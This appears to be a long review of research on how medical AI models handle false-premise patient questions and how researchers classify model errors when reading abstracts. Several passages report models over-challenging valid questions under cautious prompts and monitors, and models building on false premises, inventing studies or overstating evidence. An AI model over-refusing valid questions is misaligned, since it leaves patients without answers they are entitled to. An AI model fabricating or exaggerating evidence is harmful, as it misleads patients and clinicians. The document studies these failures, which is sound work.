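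On a subset of 359 false-premise questions, GPT-5 answered 91% adequately, GPT-4o 86% and Claude Haiku 4.5 84%. Three versions of Llama answered 44% to 51% adequately. GPT-5's score may be too high, because it helped decide which premises were false and then graded the answers. The test would have excluded any false premise that GPT-5 classified as true.

GPT-4o thus scored 6% on one set of English health questions and 86% on another. The search questions are short and their premise is easy to see, while the cancer questions include it within a longer story. This difference probably explains part of the gap, but the selection of hard questions and the stricter scoring must explain some of it too. To measure the story's effect, researchers would have to ask about the same premise with and without the story.

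### Correcting the premise and answering anyway

Physicians can also identify false premises, without relying on model failures to reveal them. Sambara and colleagues started with 33,090 exchanges from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients' questions. They used GPT-5 to find replies in which the clinician rejected the patient's assumption and did not answer the question as asked. The resulting dataset, MedRedFlag, contains 1,103 questions in which clinicians corrected 1,875 false assumptions.

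That is about 3% of the exchanges, but the true share is probably higher. A physician checked 60 of the exchanges GPT-5 had passed over and found one that belonged in the collection. If that rate is typical, GPT-5 missed about 500 more. The definition also leaves out every case in which the clinician corrected a belief and still answered the question.

The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models and measured whether each answer addressed at least one false assumption and whether it still supplied what the physician had withheld. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe and asks how to remove a splinter from it. The toe is red, which calls for a prompt in-person examination because she has diabetes. Any instructions for removing the splinter counted against the model, even if it also told her to see a doctor.

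| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Still gave the withheld answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

For GPT-5 the two figures add up to 161%, so at least 61 of its 100 answers did both. The correction was often easy to overlook. Physicians read ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed the assumption, and in three the correction made up at most 5% of the text. A patient with a sore toe could skip the warning and follow the numbered steps.

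Even when the prompt listed the false assumptions, GPT-5 gave the withheld answer 60% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 33% of the time, although all five models addressed at least one false assumption in 92% or more of their answers. Finding a false assumption and not relying on it are evidently separate abilities, and the models were much better at the first.

The second measure treats the physician's choice as correct, though Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that physicians can be wrong. A clinician replying quickly on Reddit may leave something out, and some patients would be better off with both the warning and the information. In the splinter case, though, the instructions could do real harm.

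### What caution does to valid questions

A model that challenged every question would do very well on most of these tests. Sambara and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 50 questions that clinicians had answered directly and found no unnecessary redirection. This is reassuring, but with only 50 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. They also seem to have tested GPT-5 only as it ordinarily behaves, without extra instructions to be careful.

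Extra instructions can have drawbacks. Zhu and colleagues used GEPA, an automated method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. They also added a cautious "monitor" to MDAgents, a system in which copies of a model play doctors discussing a case. They measured false alarms on the 150 questions in which physicians had found no false premise. The table shows scores before and after each change. It includes PubMedQA, a benchmark of research questions with abstracts as evidence, because that task is the closest of their benchmarks to reading medical papers.

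| System | False premises corrected | Valid questions left unchallenged | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, optimised prompt | 12% → 68% | 88% → 59% | 67% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, optimised prompt | 41% → 88% | 96% → 68% | 82% → 78% |
| GPT-4o in MDAgents, with monitor | 2% → 81% | 90% → 35% | 77% → 73% |

The paper's summary says that optimised prompts raised correction to 80% at the price of false alarms on 41% of valid questions. Those figures belong to different models. The 41% is GPT-4o's, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 32%. (The text gives Gemini's gain as 80% and the table as 88%.)

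The valid questions are also unusual, because a model wrote each one to contain a false premise and it was included because the same model didn't object when answering it. The high scores before the change therefore partly reflect how the questions were selected. Many of the questions also come close to containing a false premise. In one, parents ask how to prepare a three-year-old for the removal of an eye. The model meant the question to assume that surgery was the only treatment, but the physicians thought the family had already made its decision. More caution might do less damage to answers when the question isn't close to a false premise.

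In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested many more ways of catching false premises and found the same trade-off across several models and four sets of questions. The results below are for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth, with 100 questions of each kind and no documents supplied. An answer to a valid question counts as normal if any unnecessary qualifications it contained were minor. The last column assumes that 13% of questions have false premises, as in Wang and colleagues' sample of chatbot conversations.

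| Method | False premises corrected | Valid questions answered normally | Handled well overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just ask the question | 29% | 100% | 91% |
| Prompt optimised on both kinds of question | 50% | 97% | 91% |
| Tell the model to look for errors first | 54% | 73% | 71% |
| Extract the premises and check each one | 57% | 68% | 67% |
| Prompt optimised on false premises only | 97% | 25% | 34% |
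| Decide first whether any premise is false | 92% | 5% | 16% |

The last two methods would be close to useless in normal use because they challenged or avoided most valid questions, though they look excellent if judged on false premises alone.

Wang and colleagues conclude that just asking the question is best overall. On these figures, the prompt optimised on both kinds of question does equally well, and it would do better if more than one question in eight had a false premise. They note that the share of such questions may well be higher in medicine, where patients know less about the subject. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers, and the people who checked its grading had no medical training, so they checked it on other sets of questions. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

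As with general-knowledge questions, the models' weak point was judging whether a premise was true. When Gemini 3 Flash was given Wang and colleagues' cancer premises as statements, it rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Letting it search the web made little difference (36 of 116), and having it reason before answering reduced the number of true premises it accepted to 25. No model tested accepted more than 42% of the true premises.

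Some of this may come from the task itself. The prompt allowed only "true" or "false", not "unknown". Patients' questions contain many premises about the patient, such as a wife's diagnosis, that no document can confirm. A checker that treats whatever it can't confirm as false will reject these.

### A thousand questions

The share of a weak checker's challenges that are mistaken depends on how rare false premises are. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 questions contain a false premise, and that a checker is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question. It catches 80 of the 100 false premises. It also wrongly challenges 20% of the other 900 questions, or 180, so 180 of its 260 challenges are mistakes.

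In general, if p is the share of questions with a false premise, r the share of those that the checker catches, and a the share of valid questions that it lets through, then the share of its challenges that are justified is

pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

The next table keeps the checker the same and changes only p.

| Questions with a false premise, of 1,000 | Caught | Valid questions wrongly challenged | Challenges that are justified |
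|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (about the share in MedRedFlag's source) | 24 | 194 | 11% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 160 (about the share in the search questions) | 128 | 168 | 43% |
| 500 (a test with equal numbers of each) | 400 | 100 | 80% |

On a test with equal numbers of questions with true and false premises, four in five of the checker's challenges are justified. At the lower, more realistic shares of false premises, most of its challenges would be unjustified.

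If 100 of 1,000 questions contain false premises, a system that accepted every premise would handle 900 questions properly. This checker handles 800, catching 80 false premises and accepting 720 true ones. It may still be worth using, because the two kinds of mistake differ in how much harm they do. The checker is worthwhile if catching a false premise does, on average, more than 180/80 = 2.25 times as much good as a wrong challenge does harm. Correcting the family who thinks lymphoma is untreatable could easily do that much good. The checker would have to accept 91% of true premises to reduce its wrong challenges to 80, the number of false premises it catches.

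### Premises about an abstract

A system that answers from an abstract has an easier job because the short text settles many of the premises. But an abstract leaves out most of the paper, so a checker that treats "not stated" as "false" would challenge many reasonable questions. The coffee abstract gives an example of each case.

| Question | Premise | What the abstract says | Sensible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
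| Why did the researchers adjust for smoking? | They adjusted for smoking | Supports it | Answer, noting that the reason is general knowledge |
| Why did they stop giving people coffee after twelve years? | They gave people coffee | Contradicts it | Explain that the study only observed what people drank |
| How did they find out who drank coffee? | They found out somehow | Implies it but gives no method | Say that the abstract does not describe the method |
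| Was the funder involved in the analysis? | The study had a funder | Does not mention one | Say so, and suggest looking in the full paper |

Only the second question needs a correction. A checker limited to "true" and "false" might also label the last one's premise false, although most studies have a funder. A third verdict, "not settled by the text", would avoid that. Mistakes would also matter less, because telling someone that the abstract doesn't mention a funder does little harm even if they already knew.

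None of the tests of patients' questions measured this directly. The nearest evidence, from tests that gave models texts to read, is mixed. When Sambara and colleagues added five passages from textbooks and a clinical reference work, all five models addressed false assumptions less often. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 75% and MedGemma from 71% to 36%, although they also gave the withheld answer less often. The passages may have had little to do with the mistaken assumption. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the web pages behind each cancer myth, along with Wikipedia's page on the type of cancer. Without any instruction to look for errors, it corrected 40% of the false premises instead of 29%, and it still answered all the valid questions normally. With 100 questions of each kind, some of that gain could be chance, but the result suggests that a relevant text can help a model notice a false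 premise without making it challenge valid questions. An abstract that the user asks about is likely to be relevant.

The percentages from patients' questions should not carry over to questions about abstracts, because they depend on how researchers chose the questions, and none of these studies sampled the questions people ask about abstracts. A clinician checking a trial result may make fewer false assumptions than a frightened patient, or different ones, for example about whether the study was randomised. Anyone building a system to answer questions about abstracts would need to label a sample of its users' questions and count how many valid ones the system challenges.

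The tendency to notice a false premise but still build on it is likely to carry over, because it persisted even when the models had a list of the false assumptions. A model could tell the woman's child that the coffee study was observational and still recommend four cups a day. A better reply would say that the study does not show that coffee protects anyone, decline to recommend a number of cups, and address the woman's rising blood sugar, which she should discuss with her doctor no matter what she drinks.

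## How researchers have classified these errors

If a model describes the coffee study as observational and then recommends four cups a day, researchers could classify the mistake in several ways. One might call it a reasoning error, because the advice does not follow from the model's own description of the study. Another might say the model accepted a false premise. Any figure for how often models make each kind of mistake depends on such choices.

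### Overlapping labels

Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Discovery*, surveyed research that used language models to match patients to clinical trials. They found no accepted classification of the models' errors, and the existing labels overlapped. Three teams treated "incorrect reasoning" and "lack of knowledge" as separate errors, although a lack of knowledge often causes incorrect reasoning. Another team separated reasoning errors from reading comprehension errors. But the team counted cases where a model ignored the text and reasoned from what it had learned in training as comprehension errors, when they would also fit the reasoning label.

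Ghosh and colleagues propose sorting errors by where they arise. An information isolation error means the model missed or misread something in the patient's record or the trial's criteria, such as a measurement, a date or the word "not". Reasoning errors include failing to draw a conclusion that an expert would draw, contradicting information in the prompt, and reaching a decision even though necessary information is missing. In an inconsistency error, the model's explanation and its final answer do not match.

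A decision made without the necessary information is the closest of these to an unsupported inference, but the scheme groups it with its opposite, the failure to infer enough. Ghosh and colleagues designed the scheme for patient records, not abstracts, and did not count errors under it.

### Wrong verdicts on abstracts

Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, came closer to classifying misreadings of abstracts. They trained two small models (3 billion parameters each) to rate how far an abstract supports or contradicts a claim. They then took 200 verdicts that disagreed with the answer key, 20 per model from each of five test sets. Two annotators sorted these apparent mistakes in a fixed order.

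The annotators read the claim first. If it was too vague or badly formed to judge, they labelled it a bad claim and stopped. Otherwise they read the abstract and reached their own verdict, which sometimes agreed with the model rather than the answer key. They examined the model's reasoning for errors only if they agreed with the answer key.

| Category | Meaning | Cases, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction also acceptable | The model's verdict is defensible | 127 |
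| Bad claim | Nobody could judge the claim properly | 12 |
| Knowledge error | The model misreads the abstract, overlooks evidence or adds unsupported details | 19 |
| Reasoning error | The model reads the evidence correctly but draws a conclusion that does not follow | 42 |

Only 61 of the 200 cases were the models' own mistakes. In one, the model's output stated that the source did not directly confirm that febrile seizures make a person more prone to epilepsy, but still concluded that the source supported the claim. The annotators called this a reasoning error, whereas a detail added from memory would be a knowledge error. Both are unsupported inferences, but the scheme puts them in separate categories and gives no combined total.

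The largest category may contain more of these errors. One claim was that four treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, but the abstract covered only two of them. The label in the answer key was "neutral". The model's answer was "partial agreement", which the annotators accepted as defensible, but Jin and colleagues converted partial agreement into "support" for scoring. The key was right by the definition of entailment, because the abstract could be true even if the other two treatments did nothing. Jin and colleagues do not say how many of the 127 cases were like this.

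### Overclaims and invented studies

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) list six types of false or unfounded scientific claim that models write. They kept types that appeared in at least two earlier publications and added false citations. Three are simple errors in a name, a relationship or a number. The table gives the other three, with the researchers' examples for the first two.

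| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable claim | No trusted source supports it | Meditation activates part of the nervous system in 73% of clinical cases |
| Overclaim | It exaggerates the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a finding | Cognitive behavioural therapy eliminates all symptoms of depression |
| False attribution | It credits a made-up or incorrect source | A reference to a paper that does not exist |

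This classification separates made-up details from exaggerated findings, which is useful for summaries of abstracts. But the line between them is less clear than the examples suggest. Abu Ahmad and colleagues reserve "unverifiable" for claims worth fact-checking and regard most overclaims as too exaggerated to check. Yet the claims that therapy eliminates every symptom of depression and that coffee prevents diabetes can both be checked.

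The study had 18 models write short paragraphs about 2,500 scientific concepts from memory. No tool for counting overclaims existed, so Abu Ahmad and colleagues measured how certain the wording sounded, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the probability each model assigned to its own words. Models with extra training on scientific papers had a median certainty of 4.87, compared with 4.84 for general-purpose models. The researchers describe the specialised models as more assertive, but a difference of 0.03 points is tiny. They also did not check whether the measure identifies what people would call overclaiming. It would probably miss the second faulty coffee answer, "Adults who drink coffee are less likely to develop diabetes", which covers too many people but sounds no more certain than the abstract.

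In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) identified overstatements by hand. In August 2025, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT o4-mini-high a 2021 German guideline on a group of rare lymphomas, and each model searched the web and drafted an update. The researchers sorted the errors in the drafts into overstated evidence, oversimplification, wrong data, invented studies, citation errors and mistakes about a drug's regulatory status.

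GPT's draft had 62 errors, including 15 cases of wrong data and 12 invented studies. Gemini's had 36. Both models tended to overstate evidence, for example by calling a modest effect "practice-changing", and Gemini was especially likely to present early results as grounds for standard treatment. These totals come from one draft per model, so they are weak evidence of how the two models compare in general.

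The category also does not record whether the exaggeration came from the model or from its source. News reports made up 5 of the 26 sources GPT cited and 14 of the 62 Gemini cited. A model that repeated a news report's exaggeration of a trial would get the same label as a model that exaggerated an accurate abstract.

### Failing to notice a faulty question

*PaperMind* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a category for questions that a model should have challenged. In one test, models used search tools to answer 294 questions that peer reviewers had asked about computer-science papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorted the failures of Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small open model, into eight categories.

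Seven of these describe mistakes in how the model went about the task: misunderstanding the question, planning badly, misusing a tool, stopping the search too soon, choosing poor search terms, making little use of the evidence it found, and relying on generic assumptions about academic papers. The eighth is "failure to detect question error".

Zhao and colleagues define this last category in two ways. In their main text, it covers reviewers' questions that rest on incorrect assumptions, which the model answers without challenge. For the coffee abstract, one such question is "Why did the coffee drinkers develop more diabetes?" In their appendix, the category covers questions that the paper does not address, where the model speculates instead of saying so, such as "How does coffee prevent diabetes?" A single count for the category would not distinguish between these two errors.

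The category for generic assumptions is also hard to apply. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "the paper does not explicitly state", which they treat as a way of avoiding the evidence. But when a paper does not address the question, saying so is correct, and not saying so is a failure to detect a question error. For questions about abstracts, that reply will often be correct. Whoever assigns the label must therefore know what the paper contains.

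### Exam questions and patients' notes

Two other schemes are useful for comparison, although neither classifies misreadings of abstracts. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) classified OpenAI o1's mistakes on US medical licensing questions. Of the 37 mistakes that remained after they removed faulty questions, 11 were about the weight given to clinical details, 11 about treatment choice, 9 about diagnosis and 6 about basic principles.

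These categories are based on a doctor's work, so they don't separate the steps of reading a study. Misunderstanding a p-value, for instance, counts as an error of basic principle, as do mistakes about medical ethics such as failing to consult a patient's legal guardian. The category alone therefore doesn't show how well a model interprets trial results.

*Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025) classifies the errors GPT-4 made when interpreting cancer patients' notes. The scheme first separates comprehension errors from reasoning errors, then divides them into nine specific types. Several are named after human biases, such as anchoring bias, which means giving too much weight to one piece of information. These names describe patterns in GPT-4's text and do not establish that it has the same biases as a doctor.

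One type of error, "premature closure", occurs when a model reaches an appropriate answer without enough evidence. This is close to an unsupported inference that happens to be true. Liu and colleagues use almost the same term for settling on a diagnosis or plan without considering alternatives, and they classify it under treatment decisions.

To see how much the errors mattered, Kenaston and colleagues also looked at clinicians' ratings of GPT-4's recommendations for prostate cancer, which ran from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (the best care). Recommendations with reasoning errors scored markedly lower. Confirmation bias, anchoring bias and serious omissions were most often linked to the lowest ratings. Similar ratings for summaries of abstracts would help answer Grawitch's objection that a change of tense can count as much as a missing dose.

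### Where the categories leave gaps

The next table groups each scheme's categories by the three ways unsupported content can enter an answer. The researchers did not use these headings, so some placements are debatable.

| Scheme | Source's wording | Model | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | None | Information isolation, reasoning and inconsistency errors | None |
| Jin and colleagues | None | Knowledge and reasoning errors | Bad claim |
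| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | None | Wrong name, relationship or number; unverifiable claim; overclaim; false attribution | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | Seven categories, from misunderstanding the question to generic assumptions | Failure to detect question error |
| Knauer and colleagues | None | Overstated evidence, oversimplification, wrong data, invented studies, citation errors, regulatory errors | None |
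| Liu and colleagues | None | Errors in weighing information, treatment, diagnosis and basic principles | None, because they removed faulty questions first |
| Kenaston and colleagues | Chart context error | The other eight types | None |

The column for the source's wording has only one entry, which covers errors GPT-4 made because of the layout of a patient's notes, not because authors exaggerated their findings. Jin and colleagues judge claims against the abstract and acknowledge that their method does not assess study design or risk of bias. Under their scheme, a model that accepted the spun conclusion of the breast cancer trial would not be counted as making an error.

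Of the two entries in the question column, only Zhao and colleagues' category concerns how the model responds to a bad question. Jin and colleagues' "bad claim" includes claims about made-up medical concepts, but their annotators assessed nothing further after applying the label, so it does not show whether the model noticed the problem.

Researchers who studied one kind of error have divided it further. Cancer-Myth sorts false premises by subject, Peters and Chin-Yee distinguish three types of broad claim, and Sathyanathan and colleagues describe how the reasoning went wrong in 240 answers that supported false claims. None of these classifications was meant to cover all three columns.

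### The coffee answers under two schemes

The table below applies two of the schemes to the four faulty coffee answers to show how far the labels can differ. Jin and colleagues classify verdicts on claims, so the second column assumes that a model read each answer and judged that the abstract at least partly supported it. Abu Ahmad and colleagues classify the claims themselves.

| Faulty answer | Jin and colleagues | Abu Ahmad and colleagues |
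|---|---|---|
| Drinking coffee lowers the risk of diabetes | Reasoning error if the model noted that the abstract reports only an association; knowledge error if it misread the association as an effect | Overclaim, unless other research justifies it |
| Adults who drink coffee are less likely to develop diabetes | Reasoning error if the model noted who took part; knowledge error if it overlooked this | Overclaim, unless other research justifies it |
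| Coffee drinkers had a lower rate, and it was lowest at three to four cups a day | Acceptable if the verdict was "partial agreement" | Unverifiable, unless a trusted source reports the same pattern |
| Compounds in coffee slow the absorption of glucose | Knowledge error, if the model added the support from memory | No error if a trusted source describes the mechanism |

The made-up detail about cups gets the most lenient label under Jin and colleagues' scheme because half of the sentence is correct. Under Abu Ahmad and colleagues' scheme, the label depends on what other studies found, which is irrelevant to someone who asked about this study.

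The last answer responds to the question "How does coffee prevent diabetes?", which assumes that coffee prevents diabetes. Neither scheme records the question, so an answer that accepts this assumption but describes glucose accurately would not be classified as an error.

The labels in the second column also depend on the model's written reasoning. If a model gives only a verdict, an annotator can't tell whether it misread the abstract or read it correctly and drew the wrong conclusion. Even written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

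### How well annotators agreed

| Scheme | Origin of the categories | Who assigned them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Review of the models' mistakes | Two annotators | Consensus after discussion |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | Earlier publications | Software, with human checks of two types | Kappa of 0.30 on whether claims were factual |
| Zhao and colleagues | Defined by the researchers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human checks covered a different task |
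| Knauer and colleagues | Defined by the researchers | Manual review | Published kappas concern other tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | Themes found in batches of five mistakes | Two coders | Consensus after discussion |
| Kenaston and colleagues | Themes found in 150 answers, until the last 25 added nothing new | Two annotators | Kappa of 0.85 to 0.89 |

Consensus improves the final labels but conceals how often the annotators disagreed at first. Cohen's kappa is more informative. Its formula uses the observed agreement, p_o, and the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

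κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In Abu Ahmad and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed on whether a claim was factual 72% of the time. Kappa was 0.30, which implies they would have agreed about 60% of the time by chance. For claims from the arts and humanities, raw agreement was slightly higher, at 73%, but kappa was only 0.06, so nearly all of that agreement could be due to chance. The life sciences had the highest kappa on this question, at 0.57.

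Kenaston and colleagues' much higher figures may be partly due to their detailed rubric, which gave criteria and examples for each type. The tasks also differed, as their annotators compared answers with a patient's notes, whereas Abu Ahmad and colleagues' annotators judged claims against a survey paper and extracts from web pages. Comparing the two kappas therefore does not show which set of categories is better.

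Even before classifying errors, people can disagree about whether an abstract supports a claim. Jin and colleagues had three people with biomedical training rate 100 pairs of claims and abstracts, then discuss their differences. On a simple scale of support, contradiction or neither, their individual verdicts matched the eventual consensus for 73, 75 and 78 pairs. On a five-point scale, they matched it for only 54, 57 and 69. If one of these people had written the answer key alone, a model that always gave the consensus verdict would be marked wrong on 22 to 27 of the 100 pairs, even on the simple scale.

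### How a wrong answer key produces model errors

When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer can be marked as an error, and a researcher may then assign it a cause. One of Jin and colleagues' test claims was that software exists for automatically analysing a certain kind of microscope image. The claim was labelled as supported by the source, but the source described how to create such images and did not discuss analysing them. A model that correctly answered "not enough information" was therefore marked wrong.

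Converting questions into claims can introduce such errors. To build one test set, Jin and colleagues took yes-or-no research questions with known answers and turned each into the claim that "yes" would imply. Where the original answer was "no", the label became "contradict". But the answer may be "no" only because the study found no significant difference, and a careful model's output of "not enough information" would then be marked wrong. In that set, the annotators judged 20 of the 40 sampled mistakes acceptable.

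Liu and colleagues traced the exam questions back to the websites that first published them. Of the 63 questions that o1 had apparently got wrong, 14 depended on a missing figure and 12 had ambiguities that the websites had since corrected. One of the ambiguous questions described a baby with a heart murmur. The corrected version adds that the baby's muscles go into spasm during a blood pressure reading, a classic sign of a genetic deletion. Without that sign, the symptoms could also fit exposure to alcohol in the womb, and a model that chose this answer would seem to have failed at diagnosis. Excluding the 26 faulty questions lowers o1's error rate from 4.9% to 3.0%.

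GPT-5.2 Pro pointed out a problem with six of the 26 questions, while o1 and o3-mini did not point out a problem with any. Liu and colleagues excluded these questions from their classification, so its categories do not include the models' failures to notice the faults.

The more accurate a model is, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that come from errors in the answer key. Suppose a key has the right label for 900 of 1,000 claims, and a model judges 90% of claims correctly whether or not the key is right. The model makes 90 real mistakes on the correctly labelled claims. On the other 100, it gives 90 correct answers that are marked wrong, so half of its 180 apparent mistakes are correct answers. A model that is right 98% of the time makes only 18 real mistakes on the correctly labelled claims but has 98 correct answers marked wrong, so more than four in five of its apparent mistakes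 are correct answers.

Jin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues rechecked only answers that disagreed with the answer key, so a model that gave the same wrong answer as the key would have counted as correct. Their reviews can therefore only lower a model's error count, by removing correct answers that had been marked wrong.

### When a model assigns the labels

A model judge can sort thousands of answers, but it adds its own mistakes to those already in the answer key. Kenaston and colleagues tested this by having models apply their scheme to answers that people had already labelled. The models were fairly good at detecting that an answer contained an error but much worse at identifying the type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human labels for 31 of 120 mistakes (26%) when it worked down the scheme's tiers, and for 53 (44%) when it considered each specific type separately.

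This test used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer judges may do better. Still, its results are a reason for caution about Zhao and colleagues' breakdown, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 77% of the failures as stopping too soon. Their definition of that category mentions an unusually small number of steps, which a judge can easily see in the search record. Weak use of evidence is harder to recognise, so the judge may have favoured stopping too soon as the explanation.

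Agreement with an expert can also overstate a model judge's accuracy. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to flag false statements in another model's reasoning, and a physician agreed with 96 of a sample of 100 flags. This suggests few false alarms, but we can't tell how many false statements the judge missed because the sample included only statements it had flagged.

GPT-5-mini also divided the statements into those that contradicted known facts and those that contradicted the question. About 64% contradicted the question when the questions were drawn from PubMed abstracts, compared with less than 5% on the licensing questions. This is rare evidence that the mix of errors changes when the material comes from abstracts. However, a judge following these definitions would have no reason to flag "coffee lowers the risk of diabetes", because it contradicts neither the coffee abstract nor any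 known fact.

### Why the counts cannot be added together

Failures of reasoning account for 69% of the 61 real mistakes in Jin and colleagues' sample, and Kenaston and colleagues put the share at 85%. The two percentages are not comparable, because Kenaston and colleagues' "reasoning" category includes factual errors, many of which Jin and colleagues would call knowledge errors.

Researchers use "hallucination" even less consistently. Knauer and colleagues use it only for studies that do not exist. In a separate test of citations, Jin and colleagues use "content hallucination" only when the cited article exists but does not support the claim. They found rates of 45% to 53% for GPT-5 across five common citation styles, and Knauer and colleagues would not have counted any of those cases as hallucinations.

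The studies also counted different units. Jin and colleagues gave each wrong verdict a single label and sampled equal numbers of them from five test sets of very different sizes, so their totals don't reflect the models' usual mix of errors. Kenaston and colleagues allowed several labels per answer. Knauer and colleagues counted every error in a long document, where one paragraph could contain several. The same annotators would have to apply one set of definitions to answers from all these tasks to determine whether one kind of error is more common than another across them.
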